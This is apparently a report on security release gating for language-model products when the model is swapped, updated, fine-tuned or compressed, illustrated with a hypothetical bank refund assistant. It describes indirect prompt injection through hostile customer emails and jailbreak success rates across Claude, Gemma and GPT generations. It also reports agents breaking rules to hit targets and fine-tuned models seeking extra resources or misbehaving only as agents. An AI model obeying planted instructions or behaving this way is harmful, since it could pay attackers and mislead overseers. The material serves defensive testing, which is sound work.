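# Release gating on model changes: scanner sweeps, attack scenarios, blocking thresholds and security sign-off

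## What a release gate is and what counts as a model change

A release gate is a checkpoint that a change must pass before it reaches users. The gates in this report apply to products that contain a large language model, a program trained on text that answers requests written in ordinary language. Models differ in which attacks they resist, so when a company replaces or updates the model, its earlier security tests are evidence only about the old one. The company releases the change only after testers have attacked the product with the new model, the company has compared the results with limits it set in advance, and a person accountable for security has approved the release.

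### How the product is put together

The model is one of several parts of the system. The company writes instructions, usually called the system prompt, which the model receives before every conversation. A search component may fetch documents relevant to the customer's question. The model can call tools, which are functions in other software, and filters inspect the text going in and coming out. The company also chooses settings such as the temperature, which controls how much the answers vary from one run to the next.

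A hypothetical bank runs a support assistant that reads customer emails, looks up accounts and can issue refunds of up to $200. The bank rents access to a model it did not train, using the provider's API (application programming interface), which lets one program send requests to another. Bank staff wrote the assistant's instructions, and the bank's own code pays the refunds. Anyone can email the assistant, so the model regularly reads text from strangers while it can move money. The provider has now announced that it will retire the model.

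Replacing a model can take a very small edit. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tells customers moving from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 to start by changing the name "claude-3-7-sonnet-20250219" to "claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929" in one line of code. According to Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1*, customers of its Managed Agents service need to change only the name. Other moves take more work. Anthropic's *Migration guide* describes Claude Opus 5 as a drop-in upgrade for Claude Opus 4.8, yet lists two breaking changes, which make existing code fail. Programmers tend to notice breaking changes quickly because requests return errors, but there is no error message when the new model is easier to talk into giving a refund.

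Customers cannot always decline a model change. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists tentative retirement dates and advises customers to test newer models well before them. Anthropic gave notice on June 30, 2025 that it planned to retire Claude 3 Opus on January 5, 2026, a little over six months later. Make, an automation platform, warned its customers in *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* that every request to Claude Sonnet 4 or Claude Opus 4 would return an error after that day. The bank can likewise choose the replacement and, within limits, the date of the switch, but it cannot keep using a retired model.

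### What counts as a model change

A model change is any change to the model behind a product. The bank's swap is one example, and an upgrade to a newer version from the same provider is another. Fine-tuning (training an existing model further on extra examples) and compression (making a model smaller and cheaper to run) also count.

Standards bodies have started to cover this wide range of changes. OWASP, a community project on software security, publishes the *Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS)*, a catalogue of testable requirements at three levels of assurance. It suggests that most production systems aim for at least the second level. At that level, the chapter *C3 Model Lifecycle Management & Change Control* requires organisations to repeat safety tests on a compressed model rather than rely on the original model's results. It also requires a new security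 evaluation when a provider changes the model, its version or the routing of requests, before organisations continue using it for high-risk work.

The routing clause matters because of silent updates, in which a hosted model's behaviour changes while its name, version and address stay the same. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) cites an Anthropic report on three faults affecting Claude Sonnet 4 in August 2025. Routing errors involved up to 16% of requests, although customers had changed nothing. Chishti and colleagues also saw a database function from the same model pass all their tests one day and fail one the next. This is weak evidence of an update, since they ran each prompt only three to five times and ordinary randomness could produce the same result. Deployers in general find it hard to tell from outside whether a model has changed or a run was unlucky.

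Rewriting the system prompt is not a model change under this definition, though it does change the product and may need its own tests. The size of the edit doesn't matter in either case. FINOS's *AI Governance Framework*, written for the finance industry, counts a configuration edit that bypasses formal change management as an unauthorised change. A bank that followed the framework could not treat the new model name as routine maintenance.

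### Where the gate comes from

The security side of release gating draws heavily on the Final Security Review, which Microsoft introduced in late 2002 and early 2003, before it released Windows Server 2003. *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle* (Lipner and Howard, 2005) lists one question for reviewers to answer: "From a security viewpoint, is this software ready to deliver to customers?" A central security team, independent of the product's developers, carries out the review two to six months before the software is complete. The reviewers interview the product team and re-examine bugs the team had dismissed as harmless. They also check whether weaknesses newly reported in similar software affect the product, and for a major version they attack the product themselves.

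Lipner and Howard say that the review is "not simply a pass/fail exercise". If it uncovers a pattern of weaknesses, they want the team to return to the phase where they were missed, as well as fix the ones the reviewers found. They report fewer security bulletins for Windows Server 2003 than for its predecessor, but call conclusive claims premature. The comparison also covers Microsoft's whole development process, so it cannot isolate the review's contribution.

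Microsoft still puts new features and "material changes" through a final security and privacy review before release, according to its *Security development and operations overview*. That wording covers a model swap only if somebody classes the swap as material, which is easy to overlook when it is a one-line change.

The automated side comes from continuous delivery, the practice of releasing software in small, frequent steps. A program tests each new build, and a quality gate lets the build proceed only if the results meet set conditions. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (Maiorano, 2026) applies this to an assistant for marketing work. The gate measures task success, context preservation, response time, safety and evidence citation. It promotes a build that meets all five thresholds, rejects one that falls below 70% of any threshold, and holds the rest for engineers to examine.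 Over 38 evaluation runs, it flagged two builds for rejection, both of which turned out to be severe regressions.

This is useful evidence that such a gate can run routinely, though it comes from a single internal system. Its method for setting the rejection line would work poorly for a security gate. The safety threshold is a 95% pass rate, which puts the rejection line at 66.5%, so a build that failed 30% of its safety tests would go to the engineers for a decision instead of being rejected.

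Chishti and colleagues see a deeper obstacle to using an ordinary quality gate. Conventional online services usually have version numbers and service agreements, but the provider of a hosted language model gives customers no specification of its behaviour to test against, and the same prompt can produce different answers. Customers therefore have to write their own specification. In the paper's example of a coding assistant, generated database code must pass more than 95% of its tests, structured output must always follow the required format, and there must be no security violations. The researchers tried the approach by hand on 25 prompts and admit that they set the thresholds by intuition, so the trial shows that the method is workable but doesn't establish what the thresholds should be.

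### Deployers and developers

A deployer runs a gate when it adopts someone else's model, and a developer runs one when it releases its own. The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) makes much the same distinction but calls deployers "System Operators". It counts anyone who adapts a model as a developer, so the bank would be both a System Operator and a developer if it fine-tuned the replacement.

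The Code is voluntary, but it separates requirements ("shall") from recommendations ("should"). Developers shall put every model they release through a security assessment. System operators shall test the system before they deploy it, with support from developers, and both shall re-run evaluations on released models that they intend to use. The Code only recommends the help that operators would most like, which is for developers to share their test findings and offer preview access and versioned APIs so that operators can evaluate a change. It also recommends that developers treat a major update as a new model and test it afresh. The standards body ETSI (2026) has since published a European standard, EN 304 223, that grew out of the same work.

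The two gates differ mainly in what their owners know and can alter. A developer can retrain a model that fails or postpone its release, but it cannot test the bank's refund tool because it does not know the bank's rules or what the bank's code will do with the model's output. The bank knows both but cannot alter the model. If the replacement fails, the bank can rewrite the instructions, add a filter, remove the model's ability to issue refunds or choose another model. It cannot delay the change indefinitely, because the old model becomes unavailable on its retirement date.

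### What the tests measure

Testers first have to decide whether the target of the test is the bare model or the whole application, with its instructions, tools and filters. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) includes the system prompt and the temperature in its description of a target. The same model can give different results in different configurations. Testing the bare model can show the bank how readily the replacement follows a malicious instruction, but the bank has to test the application to find out whether a refund goes out.

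A scanner is a program that sends many prepared attacks to a target and automatically evaluates the replies. In garak, an open-source scanner, probes generate the attacks and detectors check the replies for particular failures. An attack scenario tests for one specific harm to one application, often over several steps. For the bank, a tester might write an email that looks like a complaint but contains hidden instructions to refund an account the sender controls.

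Both kinds of test produce an attack success rate:

attack success rate = successful attack attempts ÷ all valid attempts

An attempt that ends in a network failure is not valid and is left out of the calculation. Suppose the bank's testers send 400 hostile emails, 10 requests time out, and 39 of the other 390 lead to a refund. The rate is 39 ÷ 390, or 10%.

Published figures under the same name often measure something else. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that many studies count attack goals rather than attempts, and score a goal as achieved if any one of many tries succeeds. In one comparison they examine, a new attack method scored 89% and an older one 31%, but the first figure used the best of 392 responses to each request and the second used a single response. With 392 independent tries, an attack that works 1% of the time has about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once (1 −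 0.99³⁹²). For the bank, this means giving the old and new models the same number of tries and counting successes in the same way.

Errors by the judge, the person or program that decides whether an attack worked, can also distort the comparison. If α is the true success rate, t is the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and f is the share of failed attacks that it wrongly marks as successes, the expected observed rate is tα + f(1 − α). Chouldechova and colleagues work through a case in which two systems both have a true rate of 50% and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. Because the judge makes different mistakes on the two systems, the expected rates are 46% and 60%. A team that saw those numbers for its old and new models would conclude that security had got worse, even though the true rate was the same. Checking a sample of verdicts by hand, separately for each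 model, helps protect against this mistake.

### The gate from proposal to rollout

At the bank, the sequence starts when an engineer proposes the new model and records its exact name. The team then reads the provider's release notes. A draft certification requirement from HITRUST, an information security certification body, also includes this step. Next, the team runs a full sweep, a scanner run over every applicable probe, on both the new model and the current one, whose results form the baseline. garak's *Going further* warns that scores from different probes have no common scale, so the team needs to compare the results probe by probe.

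Testers next try the attack scenarios that could cost the bank or its customers the most. During triage, they review the attacks recorded as successful in both kinds of test and discard those that the detectors misjudged. The rest form a list of findings. A finding is a confirmed, reproducible weakness with a severity rating.

The team compares the findings and success rates with the baseline and with thresholds, which are limits that block or hold the release if breached. It has to set the thresholds before testing starts, because a team facing a retirement date will be tempted to move any limit that the new model has just missed. After the comparison, the release passes, is blocked, or is held for human review.

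A named person or body accountable for the security decision then signs off on the release, and the bank keeps a record. Older project-management gates had the same purpose. Route Fifty's *How control gates can help secure the software development life cycle* (2009) recommended them partly because they deprive executives of "plausible deniability" about security. If the approver accepts an open finding, the bank records a waiver with an expiry date. OWASP's standard requires a failed validation to block deployment automatically unless pre-designated staff override it with a documented business reason, but only at the third and strictest level.

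The bank then moves a small share of its email traffic to the new model and watches for trouble before it moves the rest. OWASP asks for automatic rollback to the previous model when measures such as error rates or filter alerts pass agreed limits. The bank can roll back only while the provider still serves the old model, so the staged rollout has to finish before the old model's retirement date, and the sweep has to start early enough to allow a second attempt if the first fails.

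## How a new model can undo earlier security testing

Bank staff adjusted the assistant's instructions, tools and filters until they worked well with the old model. The new model uses the same setup, but it may refuse different requests, respond differently to text from strangers and use the refund tool in new ways.

### What differs between two models

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but which requests a model refuses can change with each release. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5 tends to give a safer partial answer to an ambiguous request instead of refusing it. *Your model upgrade just broke your agent's safety* (Zang) advises customers who move to GPT-5 to check whether these partial answers accidentally trigger tools. The bank is most exposed where it relied on the old model's refusals without noticing. If the old model declined questions about other people's accounts,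 the bank may never have written that rule into the system prompt or the code.

Models also differ in how strongly they favour the system prompt over text they retrieve or receive. Attackers exploit this by hiding commands in a document or email that the model will read, a technique called indirect prompt injection. Zang, who works for the testing-tool maker Promptfoo, describes a customer's agent (a model that acts through tools) that resisted 94% of injection attempts with GPT-4o and 71% with GPT-4.1. Zang attributes the drop to GPT-4.1 following instructions more literally, including those planted in documents. The customer fixed the problem with an output filter, tighter control of tools and a revised system prompt. Zang's explanation is plausible, but Promptfoo has an interest in the subject, and the account omits the number of attacks, so outsiders cannot check it.

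A model can refuse a request in its written answer and still take a harmful action through a tool. The bank's old model may have asked for an order number before calling the refund function, while the new one calls it as soon as an email mentions a refund. Tests of written answers alone would not reveal the difference.

Filters tuned to the old model's style can fail on a new one. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) examines a small sample of successful attacks on Claude Fable 5.1. About a fifth of the replies opened with a refusal, a caution or an educational framing, and most of those went on to supply the harmful content. A filter that classed replies by their first sentence would let them through. Providers also change their own filters' defaults between releases. According to Zang, newer stable releases of Google's Gemini block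 nothing unless the customer sets a threshold, while other releases block content rated medium risk or higher.

Greater capability can make a successful attack worse. An old model that lost track after two steps could not have completed a fraud that needed five. *JailMeter* (2026), which compares jailbreaks (inputs that get round a model's safety training) on GPT and Llama models, reports that smaller models sometimes disclosed less because they failed to follow complicated attack instructions. Capability is not the only factor, though. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made more than 271,000 injection attempts on 13 models. Success rates ranged from 0.5% to 8.5%, and the paper attributes the differences more to model family and training than to capability.

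### Negative flips

A negative flip is a case that the older model got right and the newer one gets wrong, even though the newer model is better on average. Chishti and colleagues take the idea from work on model updates by Echterhoff and colleagues (2024).

Suppose the bank sends the same 1,000 hostile emails to both models, and the old model resists 940 while the new one resists 960. That net gain of 20 could consist of 50 attacks that no longer work and 30 that work only on the new model. Those 30 are negative flips, and an attacker could succeed with any of them even though they failed in the bank's earlier tests.

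*RADE* (2026), a framework for running language-model systems safely, includes a simple measure of such changes:

D = Pr[g_old(x) ≠ g_new(x)]

Here x is a request from the test set, and g is the type of outcome each version produces, such as answering, declining, passing the case to a person or authorising an action. In the bank's example, D is 80 ÷ 1,000, or 8%, although the average moved by only two points. Improvements and regressions both raise D, so the team uses it to find requests to inspect. D does not count replies whose content changes but whose type of outcome stays the same.

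Some of the difference will be due to chance. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) asked each of two versions of GPT-3.5 the same opinion questions twice. The repeat answers differed 2.8% of the time for one version and 7.0% for the other, while 27% of answers changed between the versions. The bank can check for this by running the same tests twice on its old model.

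Other tests by Chen and colleagues also showed larger changes in individual answers than in average scores. GPT-4's accuracy on a US medical exam fell by about four points between March and June 2023, but 12.2% of its answers changed. On a set of visual puzzles, the June version scored about two points higher overall but failed some puzzles that the March version had solved.

### A trial on seven Claude models

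Chishti and colleagues designed their framework to catch negative flips before an update reaches users. In it, customers write their own specifications, called production contracts. A test suite groups prompts by the risks of deployment and scores each group separately, so that a gain in one cannot hide a loss in another. Compatibility gates then compare the scores with the contract and hold the update for review if any group falls short.

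The 25 prompts in their trial asked for code for authentication, data validation or structured output. The researchers ran them on Claude Haiku 3.5, Opus 3, Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. They checked whether the code worked and kept to the required format, and whether the model obeyed instructions such as supplying code without commentary.

Code for authentication and database queries stayed largely stable, but structured output varied. Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6 failed tasks that involved processing items, Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript where the researchers wanted Python, and Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in an extra layer of metadata. On a prompt with missing data, Haiku 3.5 produced the structured output, while Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6 returned an empty result on security grounds. The one unstable database function came from Sonnet 4 and failed a test for safe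 encoding a day after passing it, which is the closest the trial came to finding a security regression.

The trial was small and manual, and the researchers ran it through Claude's web interface, which gave them no fixed version identifiers and no control over settings such as temperature. The larger limitation for a security gate is that nobody attacked the models. The trial measured mostly format and correctness, so it supports testing each risk separately but provides little evidence of resistance to attack.

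A format change can still become a security problem. Suppose the bank's code reads the refund amount from a fixed place in the model's output, and the new model puts it somewhere else. The code may then have no amount to compare with the $200 limit. Unless it rejects output it cannot read, the bank could pay a refund that was never checked.

### GPT-4 in 2023 and Claude in 2025

In early measurements of how far a hosted model can change, Chen and colleagues gave identical tasks to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. The share of generated programs that ran as delivered fell from 52% to 10%. The June version had added formatting marks that stopped the programs running. Once Chen and colleagues removed the marks, 70% passed, so the code itself had improved. OpenAI offered the two versions as separate dated snapshots, although Chishti and colleagues cite the drop as drift without a version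 change.

The newer GPT-4 did better on security. The researchers asked 100 questions that a model should not answer, first plainly and then inside a popular jailbreak. GPT-4's rate of direct answers fell from 21% to 5% for the plain questions and from 78% to 31% with the jailbreak. GPT-3.5 hardly improved against the jailbreak, going from 100% to 96%, and answered more of the plain questions than before. A single jailbreak cannot represent attacks in general, and both models are now outdated. GPT-4's refusals also changed from a paragraph of explanation in March to just an apology in June, so a detector written for the old wording could have misread the new one.

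Answers can also get worse without a new model. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes routing errors that affected Claude Sonnet 4. On August 5, 2025, the company's systems began sending some requests to servers configured for much longer inputs. The error affected 0.8% of requests at first. A routine change in how the company spread its traffic then made it more common, and in the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16% of requests. Follow-up requests tended to go to the same wrong server, so some customers fared much worse than others.

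Two more faults followed in late August. One put Thai or Chinese characters into some answers to English questions. The other came from new code for choosing the next word, which could discard the most probable word. When Anthropic's engineers wrote that code, they removed an older workaround without knowing that it was masking a deeper bug.

Anthropic normally relies on benchmarks, safety evaluations and trial releases to small groups, but its evaluations did not capture the problems users were reporting. It says the evaluations were too noisy and that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The post-mortem concerns quality and does not report any loss of resistance to attack. But a deployer's tests could easily miss such a fault, because at a rate of 0.8% the routing error would have affected about eight requests in a sweep of 1,000.

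A model's harmful behaviour may also change while its name stays the same. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) cites a study by Kirgis and colleagues (2026), who tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, using the same model name. By the second test, the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

### The same attacks on successive models

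The most direct evidence comes from testing a model and its successor with the same kinds of attack. Franco did this with three Claude models and 7,826 harmful requests. One automated method rewrote each request once to make it more persuasive, and another kept searching for wording that worked. An attack counted as successful if at least four of five judge models found the reply harmful. The success rate fell from 5.76% on Opus 4.8 to 2.72% on Fable 5, then rose to 8.19% on Fable 5.1, the newest of the three.

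Some attacks became more successful and others less, which the overall rates don't show. One-shot persuasion worked on 7.63% of requests to Fable 5.1, up from 0.42% for Fable 5, but the search method's success on child-safety requests fell from 10.17% to 5.49%. Some of the overall rise occurred because Fable 5.1 refused less often, replying to 76.4% of attacks compared with 56.1% for Fable 5. Among attacks that got a reply, the search method's success rates were fairly similar, at 9.7% for Fable 5 and 12.1% for Fable 5.1, but persuasion still worked more often on Fable 5.1.

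Franco also used a different attacker model against Fable 5.1, so a better attacker may explain part of the increase. Franco argues that a stronger attacker should have raised success about equally for both methods, but this is uncertain because a one-shot attack depends entirely on the quality of the attacker's first attempt. The evidence therefore supports the direction of the change better than its size.

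*Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (Mitra, 2026) reports a similar reversal in Google's Gemma models. Mitra's program developed new attacks against each of four generations, and the attacks succeeded 21.3%, 19.0%, 33.7% and 12.3% of the time. Gemma 3 did worse than Gemma 2 and Gemma 4 in all three repeated runs. Three runs are too few to establish statistical significance, and the models also differed in size.

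Mitra then replayed the attacks developed against one generation on the others. Attacks carried over to Gemma 3 succeeded 4.5% to 6.7% of the time, compared with 33.7% for attacks developed against it directly. A bank that only replayed its old attacks could badly underestimate a new model's weaknesses. Promptfoo's *Detecting Model Drift with Red Teaming* recommends identical tests for a fair comparison and newly generated ones from time to time. A model change is a good time to run both. Old attacks are still somewhat useful, especially strong ones. In the injection competition, attacks that had beaten the most robust models worked on other models at rates of 44% to 81%.

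In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026) used human judges to compare four models with their successors. Professional testers wrote 726 prompts, half of them with images, which were given first to the original models and later to the successors. Attacks succeeded more often on GPT-5 than on GPT-4o, and more often on Claude Sonnet 4.5 than on Claude Sonnet 3.5. The newer Pixtral and Qwen models did better than their predecessors. The newer GPT and Claude models also refused less often, which may partly explain why they did worse. The Claude models had the lowest expected harm in both rounds.

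*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) covers more product families but involves no attacker. It gives agents a performance target and records whether they break ethical, legal or safety rules to meet it. Across nine pairs of older and newer models, the rate of serious violations fell in five and rose in four. Only two of the changes were clearly larger than sampling noise. The rate rose from 40.0% to 62.8% between Grok 4.1 and 4.20, and from 6.3% to 21.2% between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.5.

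In other tests, newer models resisted attacks better. In *INFUSE* (2026), a set of indirect-injection tests, attacks compromised 26.3% of runs with GPT-5 and 12.6% with GPT-5.4. *JailMeter* found that jailbreak success generally fell in newer GPT and Llama models. A model update can also be a security fix. After a new class of prompt injections was discovered, OpenAI gave the browsing agent in ChatGPT Atlas a new model trained to withstand attacks, along with stronger safeguards.

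The table counts each step from one model to its successor in the five works that give figures or a direction for individual pairs.

| Source | What it tested | Newer model safer | Newer model less safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Franco | Jailbreaks on Claude | 1 | 1 |
| Mitra | Jailbreaks on Gemma | 2 | 1 |
| Ford and colleagues | Harmful prompts, four families | 2 | 2 |
| *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* | Rule-breaking under pressure, nine families | 5 | 4 |
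| *INFUSE* | Indirect injection on GPT | 1 | 0 |
| Total | | 11 | 8 |

The newer model was safer in 11 of 19 steps. This doesn't mean the bank has a 58% chance of a safe upgrade, because several of the differences are within noise, the tests measure different things, and researchers may be more likely to publish a surprising regression. But the results don't support the assumption that a newer model is safer by default.

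Which model is more secure can also depend on where the malicious text enters. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) compares 13 models and changes only that entry point, which reversed 44.9% of the pairwise security rankings. The bank's replacement model could resist hostile emails better than the old model and still do worse on hostile text in an account record.

### Fine-tuning and compression

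A company can weaken a model's safety by training it further, even without meaning to. Kaplan cites Qi and colleagues (2024), who found that fine-tuning on harmless data can erode safety training. Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model to write insecure code, and it began giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. The effect can be small, as when Dickson (2025) fine-tuned nine open models on insecure code and 0.68% of answers were misaligned (at odds with the intended safe behaviour), compared with 0.07% without the fine-tuning.

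Kaplan fine-tuned two small open models on medical advice and varied how much of it was subtly harmful. Training on harmful advice increased the models' willingness to comply with harmful requests and to seek extra resources for themselves far more than training on correct advice did. The change was concentrated in a few kinds of behaviour, so a single score across all the tests would have missed it.

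One of the two models, Qwen3.5-9B, can reason step by step before it answers. Its behaviour worsened steadily with reasoning off as the harmful share of its training data grew, but with reasoning on it looked no different from a model trained on correct advice, even when three-quarters of the data was harmful. Operators often shorten or disable reasoning to save time and money, so a team that tests only with reasoning on may be approving a configuration its customers never use. Kaplan induced the drift deliberately in small models, and ordinary business data might have a much weaker effect.

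Chat tests can also mislead after safety training. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) gave a misaligned model further safety training on chat-style prompts. It then looked safe in chat tests but still misbehaved when it acted as an agent. If the bank fine-tunes its replacement model, it has to test what the model does with the refund tool as well as what it writes.

Compression raises the same concern, and tests of ordinary answer quality do not rule it out. Kaplan adapted the method from earlier work on whether cheaper ways of running a model, such as storing its internal numbers less precisely, make its answers worse. A compressed model could score as well as the original on everyday questions and still fail against attacks that the original resisted. OWASP's requirement to repeat the safety tests after compression addresses this possibility.

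## Which changes trigger which tests

Many changes to the bank's assistant are smaller than switching to a new model. Staff may reword its instructions every week, and a full sweep followed by manual attacks would take much longer than the edit. The bank therefore needs a trigger rule that sets in advance which tests each kind of change requires.

### A graded rule

The table gives a rule the bank could adopt. The short regression set is a fixed group of about 50 attacks and checks that the current product passes. The threat model describes in writing who might attack the assistant, how they could reach it and what they would gain.

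| Change | Scanner tests | Attack scenarios | Other steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different model family or major version | Full sweep | All critical scenarios | Security sign-off |
| Minor version, fine-tuned model or compressed copy | Full sweep | Those the change could affect | Security sign-off if any result gets worse |
| Edit to the instructions | Short regression set | None at first | Full sweep if a result moves |
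| New tool or data source, same model | Probes that reach the new part | New ones, written for the new access | Reopen the threat model before testing |
| Suspected silent update | Short regression set at once, full sweep if the change persists | Those the change could affect | Ask the provider what changed |

A release that fits several rows gets the tests in all of them, run with all the changes in place. A program can pick the rows by comparing the model name, instructions, tools and data connections with those of the last approved release. This is safer than asking the engineer who proposed the change, who has a reason to call it minor.

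Switching to a different model family triggers every test because the bank cannot assume that earlier results still hold. The new model may also have abilities the bank did not ask for. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) requires developers to manage the risks of superfluous functions, such as accepting several kinds of input when the product needs only one. If the new model can read images and the bank's code passes attachments to it, an attacker could put instructions in a photograph, and scenarios written for plain text would miss the attack.

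Minor versions still get the full sweep because providers choose version numbers, which are a poor guide to security. Claude Fable 5.1, for instance, did worse than Fable 5 in Franco's tests. Fine-tuned and compressed models get it too, because these changes typically affect all of a model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its answers (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025, *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*). The saving in this row comes from running fewer scenarios, which take up skilled people's time. A team that fine-tuned the model on refund conversations would repeat the refund and account scenarios but might skip one about leaking marketing plans.

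An instruction edit does not change the model, and the bank makes such edits too often to run a scanner sweep each time, so these edits should trigger a short set of tests instead. The set should include attacks that worked until the bank fixed the weakness, along with a few from each critical scenario. Promptfoo suggests adding checks on ordinary behaviour, such as whether a customer service agent still refuses to give out the chief executive's phone number.

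New tools and data call for threat modelling, because existing tests may not cover the risks they add. Suppose the bank lets the assistant change a customer's postal address. Every old test could still pass, since none of them involves an address, but an attacker might now redirect a replacement bank card. ETSI's standard requires threat modelling to address the risks that arise whenever an organisation adds or updates a setting or configuration option. Read strictly, this covers instruction edits too, so someone at the bank should at least check each edit against the threat model.

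### Small changes with large effects

The main objection to a graded rule is that the size of a change is a poor guide to its effect. In 2025, the version of xAI's chatbot Grok that runs on the social network X went live three times with a modified system prompt. Chauvin and colleagues report that two of these incidents were blamed on rogue employees and one on a bad update. All three changes would fall in the lightest row of the table. A short set of attacks can also miss a weakness by chance. If an edit creates a weakness that 2% of attacks would find, 50 independent attacks have a 36% chance of missing it (0.98⁵⁰).

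Random full sweeps limit the exposure but don't prevent it. Suppose the bank runs a full sweep on one instruction edit in five, chosen at random. Each sweep tests the whole product as it stands, so it can also reveal weaknesses from earlier edits. If a sweep would reveal the hole, the chance that the hole goes undetected through its own release and the next nine is about 11% (0.8¹⁰). It could still be open for weeks before a sweep finds it.

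The team also escalates from a short test to the full sweep when an attack that used to fail succeeds, after repeating the attack to rule out chance. It should investigate unexpected improvements too, because a fault in the test equipment can look like better security. The team should compare each short test with the last full sweep, not only with the previous release. Otherwise, ten edits could each weaken the product slightly without raising an alarm.

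Neither answer helps when an employee bypasses the gate, as may have happened with Grok. To guard against that, the bank needs to restrict who can edit the live instructions and keep a log of every edit. ETSI recommends that developers keep such a log.

### Pinned versions, retirement dates and fallback models

Version pinning means requesting one exact version of a model instead of a general name that the provider can point at something newer. It lets the bank choose when to adopt a new version and test it first. But Chauvin and colleagues note that customers have no practical way to verify that a pinned version stays the same. Even if the weights stay the same, the provider may change the hardware or software that runs them.

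A retirement notice should start the process of choosing and testing a replacement, because a pin lasts only until the provider retires the model. Anthropic gave customers 27 weeks' notice before retiring Claude 3 Opus. Suppose the bank needs three weeks for the sweep and scenarios, four to fix what they reveal, three to repeat the tests and four for a staged rollout. Those 14 weeks of work mean the first sweep has to begin within 13 weeks of the notice. If the bank waits for an engineer to propose a replacement, it may lose most of those 13 weeks, and the tests are then the easiest part of the schedule to cut.

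ETSI recommends that operators be able to restore a known good state. After a model's retirement date, this may require keeping a second approved model from another provider.

Requests to a retired model often fail, which interrupts the service but gets noticed. A provider can instead redirect them to another model. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) cites a notice from Together AI, which hosts other firms' models. On January 29, 2026, Together AI began sending requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, an entirely different model. A customer who missed the notice would have been running a model it had not tested under the old name.

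Fallback routing can have the same result inside the bank's own system. It sends requests to a backup model when the usual one is overloaded or unavailable. During a ten-minute outage, a backup that nobody has tested against attacks could be reading hostile emails with access to the refund tool. An attacker might cause the switch by flooding the service with requests. Each backup model therefore has to pass the gate separately, and the logs should record which model answered each email. If no approved backup is available, the assistant can pass the emails to staff.

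### Detecting silent updates

The most direct way to detect a silent update is to run test prompts on a schedule. Promptfoo suggests repeating the baseline attacks daily and generating new ones weekly or monthly. Its sample program raises an alarm when the attack success rate exceeds 15%. A rise from 3% to 14% would not trigger this alarm, so the bank should also set a limit on the change from the baseline.

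Scheduled attacks measure security directly, but frequent testing is expensive. Chauvin and colleagues mention DailyBench, a project that ran benchmark questions on five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. It is cheaper to monitor the model for any change, harmful or not, and run the attacks only after detecting one.

One such method, Model Equality Testing (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2025), compares the distributions of answers collected at two times from the same prompts to test whether they could plausibly come from the same model.

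Logprob tracking, which Chauvin and colleagues introduced in 2025, needs much less text. A language model gives every possible next token (a word or part of a word) a probability, and some providers report the logarithms of the highest ones. The method sends the single letter "x", requests one token of output and records these values. It does this ten times, then repeats the process later. The values fluctuate even when the model is unchanged, partly because of other customers' requests, so the method compares averages:

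S = (1/n) Σ |aᵢ − bᵢ|

Here n is the number of different tokens seen, and aᵢ and bᵢ are token i's average log probabilities in the earlier and later batches. To judge whether S is large, the method pools the two batches, splits them at random many times and counts how often a random split gives an S at least as large as the original. The main drawback is that many endpoints, the addresses to which programs send requests, don't return log probabilities. On OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, only 23% of the reachable endpoints did.

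Chauvin and colleagues designed their 2026 method, B3IT, to detect model changes on endpoints that return only text. At temperature zero, a model chooses the most probable next token, so most inputs produce the same first token every time. For a few, called border inputs, two tokens are so nearly tied that tiny numerical fluctuations determine which one the model chooses. In theory, as the temperature approaches zero, border inputs become extremely sensitive to small changes in the model, while other inputs become useless for detecting them.

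B3IT sends random short inputs three times each and keeps those that produce different first tokens, called border inputs. It samples five of these 50 times each as a reference, and each later check needs only three samples per input. If the model has changed, it usually gives the same first token every time on a border input. One border input is not enough, because an unchanged model that is equally likely to produce either of two tokens would also give the same token three times in a row a quarter of the time. The chance of this happening on all five, if they are independent, is about 0.1% (0.25⁵).

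Both papers tested the methods on small open models altered by fine-tuning, deleting weights or adding noise. The table shows the AUC, the chance that a method gives a changed model a higher alarm score than an unchanged one. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect detector 1. The costs assume hourly checks at GPT-4.1 prices.

| Method | Trial | AUC | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 algebra questions | 2025 | 0.878 | $332 |
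| Model Equality Testing | 2025 | 0.670 | $146 |
| Logprob tracking | 2025 | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Model Equality Testing at temperature zero | 2026 | 0.61 | $2.20 |
| B3IT | 2026 | 0.90 | $2.20 |

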